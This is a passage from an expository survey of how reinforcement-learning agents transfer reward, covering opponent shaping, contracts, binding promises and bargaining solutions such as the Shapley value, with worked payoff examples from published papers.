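An LIO agent can reward another agent's action only if it observes that action. *The challenge of hidden gifts in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Malenfant and Richards, studies help that the recipient cannot observe. Two agents each have a locked door, but there is only one key. An agent earns 0.5 for opening its own door, and both earn another 1 if both doors open. For both doors to open, the first agent to use the key must drop it where the other can find it. An agent that finds the key cannot tell whether its partner left it there or never had it.

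An agent loses nothing by dropping the key after using it, and doing so benefits both agents. Yet all nine algorithms that Malenfant and Richards first tested opened both doors less often than agents acting at random. Telling the agents whether their door was open and whether they held the key did not help. When the agents could also see their own previous action, a simple policy-gradient method succeeded far more often than chance, but the more elaborate methods they tested still failed. A correction to the learning rule, based on an agent's own policy, made success more consistent.

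The agents have a reason to leave the key but fail to connect leaving it with the later reward. An equal split would not solve this problem because both agents already receive the reward for opening both doors. Rewarding the key drop would not work either unless the environment made the drop visible.

### Free-riding on other agents' payments

Three or more agents also have to settle who should pay. Suppose cleaning lowers a cleaner's reward by 2 and raises the reward of each of two harvesters by 3. If one harvester pays the cleaner 2 to make up for the loss, it gains 1 while the other gains 3. Each harvester would rather let the other pay, and if both wait, nobody cleans. This is called second-order free-riding, where an agent benefits from cooperation that others pay for but pays nothing itself. An equal split avoids it by requiring everyone to contribute.

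Learning can make such cooperation unstable. If both harvesters start by paying 1.5, either can pay a little less and the cleaner will still clean. But if both keep reducing their payments, the total falls below 2 and cleaning stops. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2021) reports this kind of instability in learned incentives, with groups swinging between cooperation and defection. LIO learned to cooperate in three-agent Cleanup but was less effective in larger groups.

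They analysed the cause in a one-step game with ten agents. Contributors pay 1 to add 3 to a common pool, and defectors share the pool without contributing. Punishers contribute and also pay k = 0.35 for each defector they punish. For any agent, the advantage of punishing over merely contributing is

−k × (the expected number of defectors among the others).

If each of the other nine agents defects a fifth of the time, this is −0.35 × 1.8 = −0.63. Punishing is therefore the worse choice whenever anyone might defect, so agents stop punishing and contributions collapse. Punishing contributors who fail to punish can make cooperation stable, at least for some starting points, but the agents then have to enforce a second rule.

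Dong and colleagues proposed using homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to behave alike. Their method groups agents by how they affect the shared resource and adds a training penalty when agents in the same group give different rewards or punishments. If one harvester rewards the cleaners, the penalty pushes the other harvesters to reward them too. In five-agent Cleanup, cooperation rose and fell, then settled after about 3.9 million steps, with three harvesters rewarding two cleaners. Without the penalty, performance dropped sharply, especially in larger groups.

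The homophily penalty changes the agents' objectives. As with D3C, an owner might not choose to install it, because an agent without it could benefit while the others kept giving rewards. In these experiments, giving another agent 1 unit of reward reduced the giver's own reward by only 0.1, so most of what the recipient got was new reward.

### Using a model of learning to exploit the learner

LIO belongs to a family of methods called opponent shaping, in which an agent takes account of how its behaviour will change what others learn. The earliest, LOLA, short for Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, shapes others through its ordinary actions. As *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (2024) explains, a LOLA agent maximises

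V1(θ1, θ2 + Δθ2),

where V1 is its own expected reward, θ1 and θ2 are the two agents' policies, and Δθ2 is the partner's next learning step. An ordinary learner would use θ2 alone. The LOLA agent can thus choose a policy that teaches its partner to behave in a way that benefits the LOLA agent.

An agent that shapes how its partner learns may teach it to cooperate or to accept a bad deal. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (2022) trained an agent over many episodes of its partner's learning, without needing access to the partner's learning algorithm. Two such agents reached socially optimal outcomes together, but an agent trained the same way exploited an ordinary learner almost as much as possible. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023), a shaping agent averaged 0.9 per round in a repeated guessing game, while its partner averaged −0.9. The partner could have averaged 0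 by choosing at random.

*Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) found that, in the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents aware of others' learning extorted ordinary learners into cooperating on unequal terms. In the paper's version of the game, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator gets −1. Suppose the learner always cooperates and the extorter cooperates three quarters of the time. The extorter then averages 1.25 and the learner 0.5. The learner can learn to accept this because it still does better than under mutual defection, but the two players' total is 1.75 instead of the 2 they would get from full cooperation.

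Payments can have the same effect. When Yang and colleagues paired a LIO agent with an ordinary learner in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the LIO agent defected and paid its partner to cooperate. With a payment of just over 1, the ordinary learner gets about −2, the same as under mutual defection, and the LIO agent gets about −1. The LIO agent therefore takes almost the whole gain, much as the harvester did when it could make a take-it-or-leave-it offer.

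In *Games with Payments between Learning Agents*, Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos (2024) analysed payments between agents whose owners each set a payment rule and leave it fixed while the agents learn. In one Prisoner's Dilemma, each owner gets 1/3 without payments. If the first owner's agent pays the second agent slightly more than 1/3 whenever it cooperates, the first owner gets nearly 5/3 and the second just over 1/3. The total rises from 2/3 to 2, and the first owner gets almost all of the gain. In a second equilibrium the roles are reversed, and the total is only 1.

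Kolumbus and colleagues proved that, in a wide range of games, at least one self-interested owner gains by introducing payments. With two players, equilibrium payments never leave either player worse off than in the game without payments. These results are the strongest evidence in this section that selfish parties would choose to pay, because the payers bear the full cost. But the owners know the game when they choose their rules, and the analysis does not cover how they might learn those rules.

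Payments that benefit the players can also hurt someone else. In an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, the bidder who values the item most can pay the others a tiny amount to bid zero. That bidder then gets the item for almost nothing, and the seller earns nothing. Whether such payments are efficient depends on whether the seller counts as part of the group.

### Steering learners with outside money

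A planner with its own money can also guide learning agents, with some theoretical guarantees about how much it spends. In *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023) studied agents whose average regret tends to zero. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned by always using the best single strategy against the others' actual play. Many learning algorithms satisfy this condition, so the planner doesn't need to know which one each agent uses.

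Suppose two agents play a Stag Hunt in which joint hunters get 1 each, a forager gets 0.5, and a lone hunter gets 0. The planner pays every hunter a small bonus α, plus another 1 if its partner forages. A hunter now gets 1 + α whatever its partner does, while a forager still gets 0.5. Hunting is no longer risky, so both agents learn to hunt. Once they do, neither hunts alone, and the planner pays only the bonuses.

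The bonus can shrink as the game gets longer. If total regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds T, the average payment per round can fall in proportion to T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The total payment still has to grow without limit, because with any fixed budget, some learners could use up the money and return to the worse equilibrium while still meeting the regret condition.

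These guarantees require the planner to know the game, the target equilibrium and a limit on the agents' regret. The target must also be an equilibrium without payments. Joint hunting meets this condition, but mutual cooperation in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma and pulling the lever in Escape Room do not. In those games, the cooperating agent needs a payment every time, so the average payment cannot shrink to zero. The method is also harder to apply in games with several moves if the planner sees only the moves agents actually make. A fixed limit on the payment per round is then too low in some games.

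*Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removes the need to know the agents' preferences in advance. If the planner raises the payment for an action until an agent switches to it, the switching point may not reveal the agent's current preference, because past payments also influence a learner. The planner instead chooses payments that minimise the agent's total reward while the agent tries to maximise it. Over time, the average payments offset the agent's preferences between actions, so the planner can infer those preferences from the payments. With several agents, the planner also sends signals that let it study one agent at a time.

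The number of rounds this takes grows as a power of the number of action combinations. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 combinations, and each additional agent doubles that number. In larger games, a planner may need to learn from experience. *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty* (2024) trained a steering policy that observed only agents' recent behaviour in a grid version of the Stag Hunt. Its rewards led the agents to learn to hunt the stag rather than settle for hares, as they did without the rewards. In all three studies, the money for steering comes from outside the group, so the agents do not have to agree on who pays.

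### Cooperation without sharing any reward

Agents can sometimes cooperate without payments, by responding to each other's behaviour. Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, designed an agent that never observes its partner's reward. It learns to value combinations of actions for itself, then estimates how its partner fares by swapping the roles. Its cooperative policy maximises

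its own value + α × its own value with the roles swapped,

where α is the weight on the partner's position. Take a Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 4 and 0 when only one player defects. With α = 1 and a cooperating partner, the agent values cooperating at 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting at 4 + 0 = 4. The swap makes sense only if both agents have the same actions and face a similar game, although their exact payoffs can differ.

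Two such agents learned to cooperate in three simple games and earned the highest total in a small version of Cleanup. They also divided the apples more evenly than agents trained with QMIX, which optimises the team's total reward. That comparison is based on the apples each agent picked, so it doesn't show that QMIX agents would be less equal after pooling and splitting their rewards.

An agent that always followed the cooperative formula was easy to exploit. Against PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, it averaged 0.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma while its opponent averaged 3.7. Morri and colleagues therefore trained a second, hostile policy that subtracts the partner's estimated value instead of adding it. The agent keeps a running measure of how far its partner's actions fall short of cooperation. When this measure passes a threshold, the agent uses the hostile policy for a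 set number of steps and then returns to cooperating.

With this version, PPO learned to cooperate in the simple games. The table shows the two players' total reward. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and both receive the lower number. The player who named it also gets a bonus of 2, and the other gets a penalty of 2.

| Game | Best possible total | Two PPO learners | PPO and a pre-trained switching agent | PPO and a switching agent that is still learning |
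|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 6 | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 |
| Stag Hunt | 8 | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 20 | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

Switching was less useful in the small Cleanup game. The combined reward was about 14 for two PPO learners, 16 for a PPO learner with a switching agent, and 18 for a PPO learner with an agent that always cooperated. Results varied considerably between runs, so these differences are uncertain. The switching agent often punished its partner with a beam that disabled the partner for several rounds, so it couldn't clean.

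The method currently works only for two players, where each knows whom to punish. The agents don't transfer rewards, so each keeps whatever the game gives it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation already gives both players equal rewards. In Escape Room, the agents could even out their rewards only by taking turns at the lever.

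## Binding agreements to transfer reward

The two agents in Escape Room can also even out their rewards with a contract. Before either moves, the agent heading for the door promises 5.5 of its reward to the agent that pulls the lever. The environment transfers this amount automatically, leaving each agent with 4.5.

As with a designer's promises, the arrangement works only if the agent cannot break its promise once the door is open. Unlike a gift made at the same time as an action, a binding contract fixes the payments before anyone acts. Contracts also require consent, unlike the payments that left Yang and colleagues' lever-puller with a negative reward. An agent that can refuse a contract, and can predict what it would earn under it, need not accept less than it would earn without it.

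### A fine that nobody pays

Christoffersen and colleagues illustrate the idea with a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the payoffs are years in prison. Under their contract, a player that defects transfers 1.5 to the other. If both defect, the transfers cancel.

| Actions | Payoffs without the contract | Payoffs with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 and −1 | −1 and −1 |
| One cooperates, the other defects | −3 and 0 | −1.5 and −1.5 |
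| Both defect | −2 and −2 | −2 and −2 |

Without the contract, a player always gains 1 by defecting. Under the contract, a player always gains 0.5 by cooperating, because it gets −1 instead of −1.5 if its partner cooperates, and −1.5 instead of −2 if its partner defects. Both players can therefore expect −1 if they sign and −2 if they don't, so both sign and then cooperate, and neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would have the same effect.

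A fine of exactly 1.5 also gives the players the same payoffs as splitting the total equally. Two self-interested players would therefore accept an equal split in this game if the alternative were no agreement, but a player that could write the contract would ask for more than half.

### Why a single proposer reaches an efficient outcome

Christoffersen and colleagues proved a general theorem about such contracts. One agent proposes a contract, and any other agent can veto it. If nobody does, the contract adds transfers to the game; otherwise the agents play the original game. Under the theorem, every subgame-perfect equilibrium maximises welfare if the agents observe everything that happens and the set of possible contracts is rich enough. In a subgame-perfect equilibrium, the strategies form an equilibrium from every point the game could reach, which rules out threats that an agent would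 not carry out.

To see why, let W be the highest possible welfare and r(j) what agent j would get after a veto. The proposer picks behaviour that achieves W and writes a contract with two parts. The first fines any agent that departs from this behaviour, by more than the agent could gain from doing so. The second adds fixed payments that leave each other agent j with slightly more than r(j). The others accept, since a veto would leave them with less, and the fines then make everyone follow the plan. The proposer keeps almost

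W − (the sum of r(j) over the other agents).

Now suppose an equilibrium had a lower welfare, W′. Each other agent j would still get at least r(j), because it could veto, so the proposer would get at most W′ minus the same sum. The proposer would do better by switching to the contract above, so this could not be an equilibrium.

Full observation matters because the contract has to fine the agent who defected. Holmstrom's theorem does not apply here because it covers teams whose members see only total output and so cannot tell whom to fine. The contracts must also allow large fines and fixed payments. The fines deter defection and the fixed payments divide the gain, so the proposer can first maximise the total reward and then take as much of it as the others will accept.

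In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the proposer can set the fine for defecting at 2 and require its partner to transfer slightly less than 1 to it when both cooperate. The partner then ends up just above −2, its payoff under mutual defection. The proposer ends up just below 0, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, without having to defect. In two-agent Escape Room, the proposer takes nearly all of the combined reward of 9, whether it goes to the door while its partner pulls the lever or pulls the lever itself and charges its partner for leaving.

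So the division depends on who proposes, and contributions affect it only through the outside options. A designer could make it fairer by choosing the proposer at random. If the harvester and the cleaner are equally likely to propose, the harvester gets about 11 half the time and 7 the other half, for an average of 9, while the cleaner averages 3. These averages match an equal split of the surplus, and the theorem still applies because only one agent proposes each time. In any single game, however, the proposer takes the whole surplus.

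### More proposers, or smaller transfers

Two other changes that might seem fairer, letting several agents propose and capping transfers, can both reduce welfare, as Christoffersen and colleagues discuss.

With one proposer, an agent that refuses a contract gets only its outside option. With several, it may refuse in the hope that the others will accept the contract it proposed. Suppose, in an invented game, that the harvester and the cleaner each write a contract at the same time and then decide whether to accept the other's, with a coin toss if both accept. The harvester offers the cleaner 1.1 and keeps 10.9. The cleaner offers the harvester 7.1 and keeps 4.9. If the harvester expects the cleaner to accept, it does better to refuse, because it then gets 10.9 instead of an average of 9. The cleaner has the same incentive. In one equilibrium, each accepts with a probability of only 5%, so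 about 90% of the time they sign nothing and earn 8 together instead of 12. There are also efficient equilibria in which one agent always accepts and the other always refuses, but each agent prefers the one in which the other accepts.

A cap on transfers limits what a proposer can take. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a cap of 1.5, the partner would lose at most 1.5 by defecting alone, so it will cooperate only if the proposer charges it no more than 0.5. The proposer then gets −0.5 and the partner −1.5, a more even division than the 0 and −2 they get without a cap. But with a cap of 0.9, no allowed fine is large enough to deter defection, and the total falls from −2 to −4. A designer has to know the game's payoffs to choose a cap that limits the proposer without preventing cooperation.

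A proposer could also aim for fairness. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (Tłuczek, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) describes a repeated game in which a principal learns to offer contracts to agents with hidden differences in ability. Applying the same rules to all such agents can make them very unequal in wealth. The principal adapts its contracts to counter this, which it would have no reason to do if it maximized only its own reward.

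### Learning what a contract is worth

The theorem describes equilibria, but agents still have to learn to reach them. When Christoffersen and colleagues added the proposal and the vote to the game and trained agents with ordinary reinforcement learning, the agents learned to use contracts in simple games but had trouble doing so in larger ones.

One difficulty is that a contract's value depends on how agents behave under it. Suppose two untrained players in the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperate half the time at random. Without the contract, each averages (−1 − 3 + 0 − 2)/4 = −1.5. With the 1.5 fine, each averages (−1 − 1.5 − 1.5 − 2)/4, which is also −1.5. The players have no reason yet to prefer the contract, although it will be worth 1 to each once they have learned to respond to it. If they reject it, they get no practice playing under it. In a game such as Cleanup, where learning to act well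 takes many episodes, agents may give up on good contracts long before they learn to act well under them.

Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two phases. In the first, the agents play under randomly drawn contracts and learn how to act under each. In the second, they learn which contracts to propose and accept, with a realistic idea of the reward each would bring them. Agents trained this way did better in the larger games than agents that learned everything at once. In the later journal version, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) call the procedure Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning. It treats each contract as a different objective for the same agents to learn.

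In the first phase, agents cannot refuse contracts. This is harmless in a simulation, but owners of deployed agents might not want their agents to practise under contracts that the owners would never sign.

### Who decides what a contract can say

In all of these experiments, humans designed the set of possible contracts and usually left the agents one number to choose, such as the price of removing waste in Cleanup. Such a small set makes the first training phase practical, because agents can try each of, say, 21 possible prices many times. A general contract for the Prisoner's Dilemma would specify a separate transfer for each of the four outcomes, and 21 settings for each transfer would give 21⁴ = 194,481 contracts. In a video game, a general contract would need a transfer for every combination of situation and actions. Haupt and colleagues proved that richer sets of contracts lead to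 higher welfare, even when agents see only part of the game. Designers therefore have to weigh the higher welfare possible with a richer set against the difficulty of learning to use it.

The payment for removing waste also has to determine both whether an agent cleans and how much of the gain the cleaner receives. Without a separate fixed payment, a proposer may have to leave the cleaner with more than its outside option. The theorem's prediction that the proposer takes the whole gain therefore need not hold in these experiments.

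Contract sets were still small in 2026. In *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Molina Concha, Park and colleagues (2026) ran Cleanup experiments in which a principal chose how many cleaners, up to five, would join five harvesters. The principal also set a tax on the harvesters' rewards, and the proceeds went to the cleaners. Testing one contract meant training all the agents under it, so the researchers used a statistical model to predict which contracts were worth trying and tested only 20 in each run. The best contract had five cleaners and a 4% tax.

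| Division | Each harvester | Each cleaner |
|---|---|---|
| No cleaners recruited | 30.3 | – |
| Best contract found | 50.0 | 0.3 |
| Equal split of the same total | 25.1 | 25.1 |
| Equal split of the surplus | 40.3 | 10.0 |

The last two rows are calculations from the reported rewards, assuming the agents would behave the same way under those rules. The recruits' outside option was set at 0. The contract satisfied the participation condition but gave the cleaners almost nothing. An equal split of the total would have violated that condition, because each harvester would have earned about 5 less than with no cleaners. An equal split of the surplus would have left everyone better off, but the principal's objective did not favor that split.

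Agents have more freedom if they can write the terms themselves, as language models do in *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026).

### When everyone can make promises

In *Endogenous games and mechanisms* (2005), the economists Jackson and Wilkie studied games in which all players can promise payments at once, rather than one player proposing a contract that the others can veto. Each player announces what it will pay the others for every possible combination of actions. These promises are binding and don't need the recipients' consent. The players see all the promises before they play the game.

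Jackson and Wilkie proved that fully informed players who can make binding promises to transfer reward at no cost often fail to reach an efficient outcome, because each player uses its promises to change the game in its own favour. Many economists, following Ronald Coase, had expected the outcome to be efficient.

In one of their examples, two players can each give up 5 units of reward to contribute to a shared project. The first contribution is worth 4 to each player and the second is worth another 3. If both contribute, each gets 4 + 3 − 5 = 2. If only one does, it gets −1 and the other gets 4. Neither contributes, although both would gain if both did.

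Suppose each player promises to pay the other 2 for contributing. Contributing is then at least as good as refusing, and the efficient total of 4 becomes an equilibrium outcome. But the first player can do better by instead promising 1.1 for every contribution, including its own.

| First player | Second player | Payoffs if each promises 2 | Payoffs after the first player's change |
|---|---|---|---|
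| Contributes | Contributes | 2 and 2 | 1.8 and 2.2 |
| Contributes | Refuses | 1 and 2 | −0.1 and 3.1 |
| Refuses | Contributes | 2 and 1 | 2.9 and 0.1 |
| Refuses | Refuses | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

If the first player commits to giving up 1.1 when it contributes, the second player can tell that it won't contribute. The second player then does best to contribute alone, for a gain of 0.1. The first player gets 2.9 instead of 2, and the total falls to 3. The second player has the same incentive to deviate, so the efficient promises are not an equilibrium.

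Jackson and Wilkie's general test for two players uses each player's "solo payoff", which is what the player could secure if only it could make promises. A pair of promises and actions can be an equilibrium in which nobody randomises only if both players get at least their solo payoffs. In the shared project, the solo payoffs are 3 each, but no outcome is worth more than 4 in total, so no such equilibrium exists. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, the solo payoffs are also 3 each. Mutual cooperation gives both players exactly that amount, so promises can support it. Whether promises help depends on the sizes of the payoffs, even across games where the players rank the outcomes in the same order.

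### Promises that make things worse

Promises can also make the outcome of a game worse when it already has an efficient equilibrium. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives as an example a version of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight.

| First driver | Second driver | Payoffs | Payoffs after the first driver's promise |
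|---|---|---|---|
| Swerves | Swerves | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Swerves | Goes straight | 1 and 2 | −19 and 22 |
| Goes straight | Swerves | 2 and 0 | 2 and 0 |
| Goes straight | Goes straight | −10 and −10 | −10 and −10 |

The total reward is highest, at 3, when the first driver swerves and the second goes straight, which is already an equilibrium. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 if exactly that happens. This looks generous but works as a threat, because the first driver would lose so much by swerving that it will go straight whatever the second does, and the second then has to swerve. The first driver gets 2 instead of 1, the second gets 0 instead of 2, and nobody pays the 20.

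The second driver could also promise to pay 20 if it swerves while the first driver goes straight. If both make this promise, going straight becomes the better choice for each, so they crash and get −10 each. Drivers that foresaw this would not both make the promise, but neither sees the other's promise before making its own.

Jackson and Wilkie found that promises do much less damage with three or more players. Every equilibrium in which nobody randomises survives when promises are introduced, because a player can commit to an action by promising a large sum M to each of the others if it does anything else. In a two-player game, the partner can cancel this commitment by promising to return M, but in a three-player game, a partner would have to return 2M while receiving only M. All the other players could still cancel the commitment by acting together. Two players can get the same protection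 by adding a third party that takes no action in the game and holds their deposits. But inefficient equilibria also survive, so mutual defection remains possible.

Jackson and Wilkie suggest that players could avoid these problems by signing a joint contract that bans any further promises. They also point out that splitting the total equally in every outcome makes such a ban unnecessary. In the shared project, an equal split would give both players 2 if both contribute, 1.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. A player that made extra promises could only give reward away, so it could never get more than the 2 it already has. Comparisons of total reward don't show this advantage of equal splits. The players still have to agree on the equal split, and a player with a good outside option may refuse.

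### Promising a little at a time

Geffner and colleagues still let players choose what to promise, but limit the size of the promises. In each round, every player can add promises, up to a small cap, to give reward to other players or to destroy it. All players see the new promises and vote on whether to continue. If anyone votes to stop, the players choose their actions under the promises made so far.

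Their example starts with a game in which each player chooses A or B:

| First player | Second player | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 and 0 |
| A | B | −2 and −2 |
| B | A | −2 and −2 |
| B | B | 10 and −3 |

The only equilibrium is for both players to choose A, but the highest total payoff, 7, requires both to choose B. If the first player could make one promise of any size, it would have no reason to offer much more than 1. That would raise the second player's payoff when both choose B to about −2, which is just enough to make B its best response to B but less than the 0 it started with.

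With a cap of 1 per round, the first player can promise in each of six rounds to transfer 1 to the second player if both choose B. Their payoffs from both choosing B change from 10 and −3 to 9 and −2, then 8 and −1, and eventually 4 and 3. If the first player stops early or does anything else unexpected, both players end the negotiation and choose A, which gives them 0. The first player therefore continues until it has promised all 6.

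The cap makes this threat credible. When both players choose A, a player that switches to B alone loses 2. A player can change any payoff by at most 1 in one round, so it cannot remove this equilibrium before its partner has a chance to stop. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament talks, in which each side gives up weapons in steps too small for the other to exploit.

Their main theorem applies to any finite game with any number of players. If a division of the maximum welfare gives every player strictly more than some non-degenerate equilibrium of the original game does, then for a small enough cap, the negotiation has a subgame-perfect equilibrium that produces exactly this division. An equilibrium is non-degenerate, roughly, if every action a player leaves unused would be strictly worse for that player and, when players randomise, the equilibrium conditions fix the probabilities.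 A similar equilibrium then still exists after a small change in payoffs and can serve as the threat.

Most equilibria meet this condition, but exact ties between a player's actions can violate it. In another of the paper's games, the players start from an equilibrium worth 5 each and could reach an outcome worth 6 each. Each player is indifferent between two actions at the start, so the first player can eliminate the initial equilibrium with one tiny promise and one tiny pledge to burn reward. The first player then ends the negotiation, and the only remaining equilibrium gives it at least 9 and its partner about 2.

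### Reachable does not mean learned

The theorem shows that efficient agreements are possible without a privileged proposer, but Geffner and colleagues are explicit that it does not show learning agents would find them. In the example, if the first player stops after two rounds, choosing B is an equilibrium worth 8 and −1, and choosing A is still an equilibrium worth 0 each. The argument needs both players to switch to A. Learners that had come to choose B might stay there, and the first player would then not have to promise more than 2.

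The number of rounds is another obstacle. The bound in the paper grows in proportion to

(number of players) × (largest payoff) × (largest number of actions) / (cap),

so halving the cap doubles it. The paper proves that a small enough cap exists but gives no practical formula for finding it. The players must also know all the payoffs in the game, and the paper leaves open what happens when some of this information is private. For two parties with private outside options, Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already rules out full efficiency in many cases.

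The same procedure could divide the reward in different ways. The players in the example could get 4 and 3, or 6 and 1, or, with 13 promises of 0.5, exactly 3.5 each. All of these divisions are efficient and give both players more than 0, but each player prefers a different one. Geffner and colleagues suggest setting a default for when the players reach no explicit agreement, such as dividing the surplus equally or in proportion to what each player would earn without promises. In the example, equal division gives 3.5 each, but proportional division is undefined because both players would earn 0 without promises.

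They also argue that failed negotiations should do little harm, since any player can stop after the first round of small promises, and they cite evidence that people tend to avoid inefficient outcomes when their interests are aligned. Reinforcement learners may still fail to agree. With a default of equal surplus shares, the agents would learn how to make cooperation worthwhile, but the designer would again decide how to divide the gain. Without a default, the agents have to bargain over the division.

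## Which split self-interested bargainers arrive at

The harvester and the cleaner can divide their total reward of 12 in many equally efficient ways, but learning agents settle on particular divisions. Game theory has several rules to compare those divisions with, each based on a different idea of fairness.

### Four rules for dividing a gain

The Nash bargaining solution, which the mathematician John Nash proposed in 1950, is the outcome that maximises the product of the agents' gains over their outside options. For the harvester and the cleaner, this product is

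(harvester's share − 7) × (cleaner's share − 1),

which is largest when they get 9 and 3 and each gains 2. The egalitarian solution, which the economist Ehud Kalai analysed in 1977, is the efficient outcome that maximises the smallest gain. It also gives 9 and 3. When agents can transfer reward without loss, both rules amount to an equal split of the surplus.

The two rules can differ when agents cannot transfer reward. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) uses a game in which two players each choose one of two plans. If both choose the first plan, they get 4 and 1. If both choose the second, they get 2 each, and if their choices differ, they get nothing. If a shared random draw picks the first plan with probability p and the second otherwise, they get 2 + 2p and 2 − p on average. The product of these payoffs is largest at p = 1/2,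 so the Nash solution is a fair coin toss, which gives them 3 and 1.5 on average. The smaller payoff is largest at p = 0, so the egalitarian solution is the second plan. Maximising the total payoff would mean always choosing the first plan.

The egalitarian solution also requires a common unit of reward. If the second player's rewards were recorded in units half as large, one plan would be worth 4 to the first player and 2 to the second, and the other would be worth 2 to the first and 4 to the second. The Nash solution would still be a fair coin toss between the plans, but the egalitarian solution would change to the same coin toss, because it gives each player an average of 3.

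With three or more agents, subgroups matter as well. Suppose agent A can produce 12 with B, with C, or with both, and no other group produces anything. Nobody can earn anything alone, so if all three bargain together, the Nash and egalitarian solutions give each agent 4. These solutions depend only on the payoffs from full agreement and from no agreement, so they don't reflect that A needs only one partner.

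The Shapley value takes this into account by averaging what each agent adds over all the orders in which the group could assemble. A adds 12 in the four of six orders where it doesn't come first, so its value is 4/6 × 12 = 8. B adds 12 only in the order A, B, C, so its value is 1/6 × 12 = 2. C's value is also 2, since it adds 12 only in the order A, C, B.

The core is the set of divisions that no subgroup can improve on by leaving. A and B can earn 12 without C, so they must receive at least 12 between them, which leaves nothing for C. By the same reasoning, B gets nothing, so the only division in the core gives A everything. If A agreed to take 8 for itself and leave 2 each for B and C, it could then offer B 3 to work without C and keep 9. C could offer to replace B for less than 3, and B and C could keep underbidding each other down to zero.

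| Rule | A | B | C | Information needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the total | 4 | 4 | 4 | The total and the number of agents |
| Nash solution | 4 | 4 | 4 | Outside options and the possible payoffs |
| Egalitarian solution | 4 | 4 | 4 | The same, in a common unit |
| Shapley value | 8 | 2 | 2 | What every subgroup could earn |
| Core | 12 | 0 | 0 | What every subgroup could earn |

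B and C would do better if they bargained as one party. A and the pair would then need each other equally, so the Shapley value would be 6 for A and 6 for the pair, or 3 each for B and C. The core would no longer be skewed towards A, because it would contain every division between A and the pair.

In other games the core is empty. If any two of three agents could produce the 12, each pair would have to receive at least 12. Adding up the three pairs' shares counts every agent twice, so the group would need at least 18, but it has only 12. Whatever the agents agreed on, some pair could do better by leaving. The Shapley value still exists and gives each agent 4.

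### Learners that negotiate over teams

In *Negotiating Team Formation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Bachrach, Everett and colleagues (2020) tested which split learning agents reach when they can choose their partners. They used weighted voting games, in which each agent has a weight and a team succeeds if its combined weight reaches a quota. The game with A, B and C is one, with weights 2, 1 and 1 and a quota of 3.

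An agent's weight can be a poor guide to its bargaining position. If three parties hold 49, 49 and 2 seats in a parliament and a government needs 50, any two of them can form one, so the Shapley value gives each party a third.

In the experiments, five agents with weights averaging about 6 had to reach a quota of 15. The first team to agree earned a fixed reward, and agents outside it got nothing. The researchers tried two ways of negotiating:

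- In Propose-Accept, a randomly chosen agent proposed a team and a division of the reward. If everyone in the team accepted, the game ended. After a refusal, either another random agent made a proposal or negotiations broke down and everyone got nothing.
- In Team Patches, agents moved around a 15-by-15 grid with coloured patches, and each displayed the share it demanded. A deal closed when the agents standing on one patch had enough weight and their demands did not exceed the reward. After 100 steps without a deal, everyone got nothing.

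Each agent learned independently to maximise its own reward. The groups trained for 500,000 games with many combinations of weights, and the researchers then tested them on new combinations.

In both environments, most agents' average rewards were close to their Shapley values. The researchers describe the correlation as strong but give no coefficient. The match was weakest where power was very unequal. Strong agents still got more than weak ones, but the gap was smaller than the gap between their Shapley values. The match was closer when the weights were more alike, but this is weaker evidence for the Shapley value. In such games most agents' Shapley values are near 20%, so equal average shares would fit almost as well.

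Bachrach and colleagues looked for the cause of the deviation. A small neural network trained directly on examples predicted Shapley values accurately from the weights and the quota, so the calculation was not too hard for a network of that size. They then gave the negotiating agents everyone's Shapley values, and the deviation remained. They conclude that it comes from the learning process, in which each agent has to find a good strategy while the others keep changing theirs.

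The negotiation procedure could also push shares away from the Shapley value. The researchers calculated a Nash equilibrium for a simplified Propose-Accept game with ten rounds, two strong agents and three weak ones. In equilibrium, each strong agent gets 31.5%, compared with a Shapley value of 30%, and each weak agent gets 12.4%, compared with 13.3%. This equilibrium split is slightly less equal than the Shapley value, whereas the learners' splits were more equal.

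The learners negotiated competently in Propose-Accept, averaging 20.3% of the reward. A scripted bot that asked for shares in proportion to weight averaged 17.8% in the same positions, and a bot that used Shapley values averaged 18.5%. When five agents always reach a deal, their average share is 20%, so the comparison mainly shows that the bots fell below that average.

### Bargaining power and fairness

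Bachrach and colleagues treat the Shapley value as a standard of fairness because it is the only division that satisfies a short list of conditions. Interchangeable agents get equal shares, an agent that adds nothing to any team gets nothing, and an agent's value in two games combined is the sum of its values in each. Each learner tried to get as much as possible, regardless of fairness, and an agent that could complete more teams had more alternatives when it refused a low offer. The shares therefore reflected bargaining power, which the Shapley value is one way to measure.

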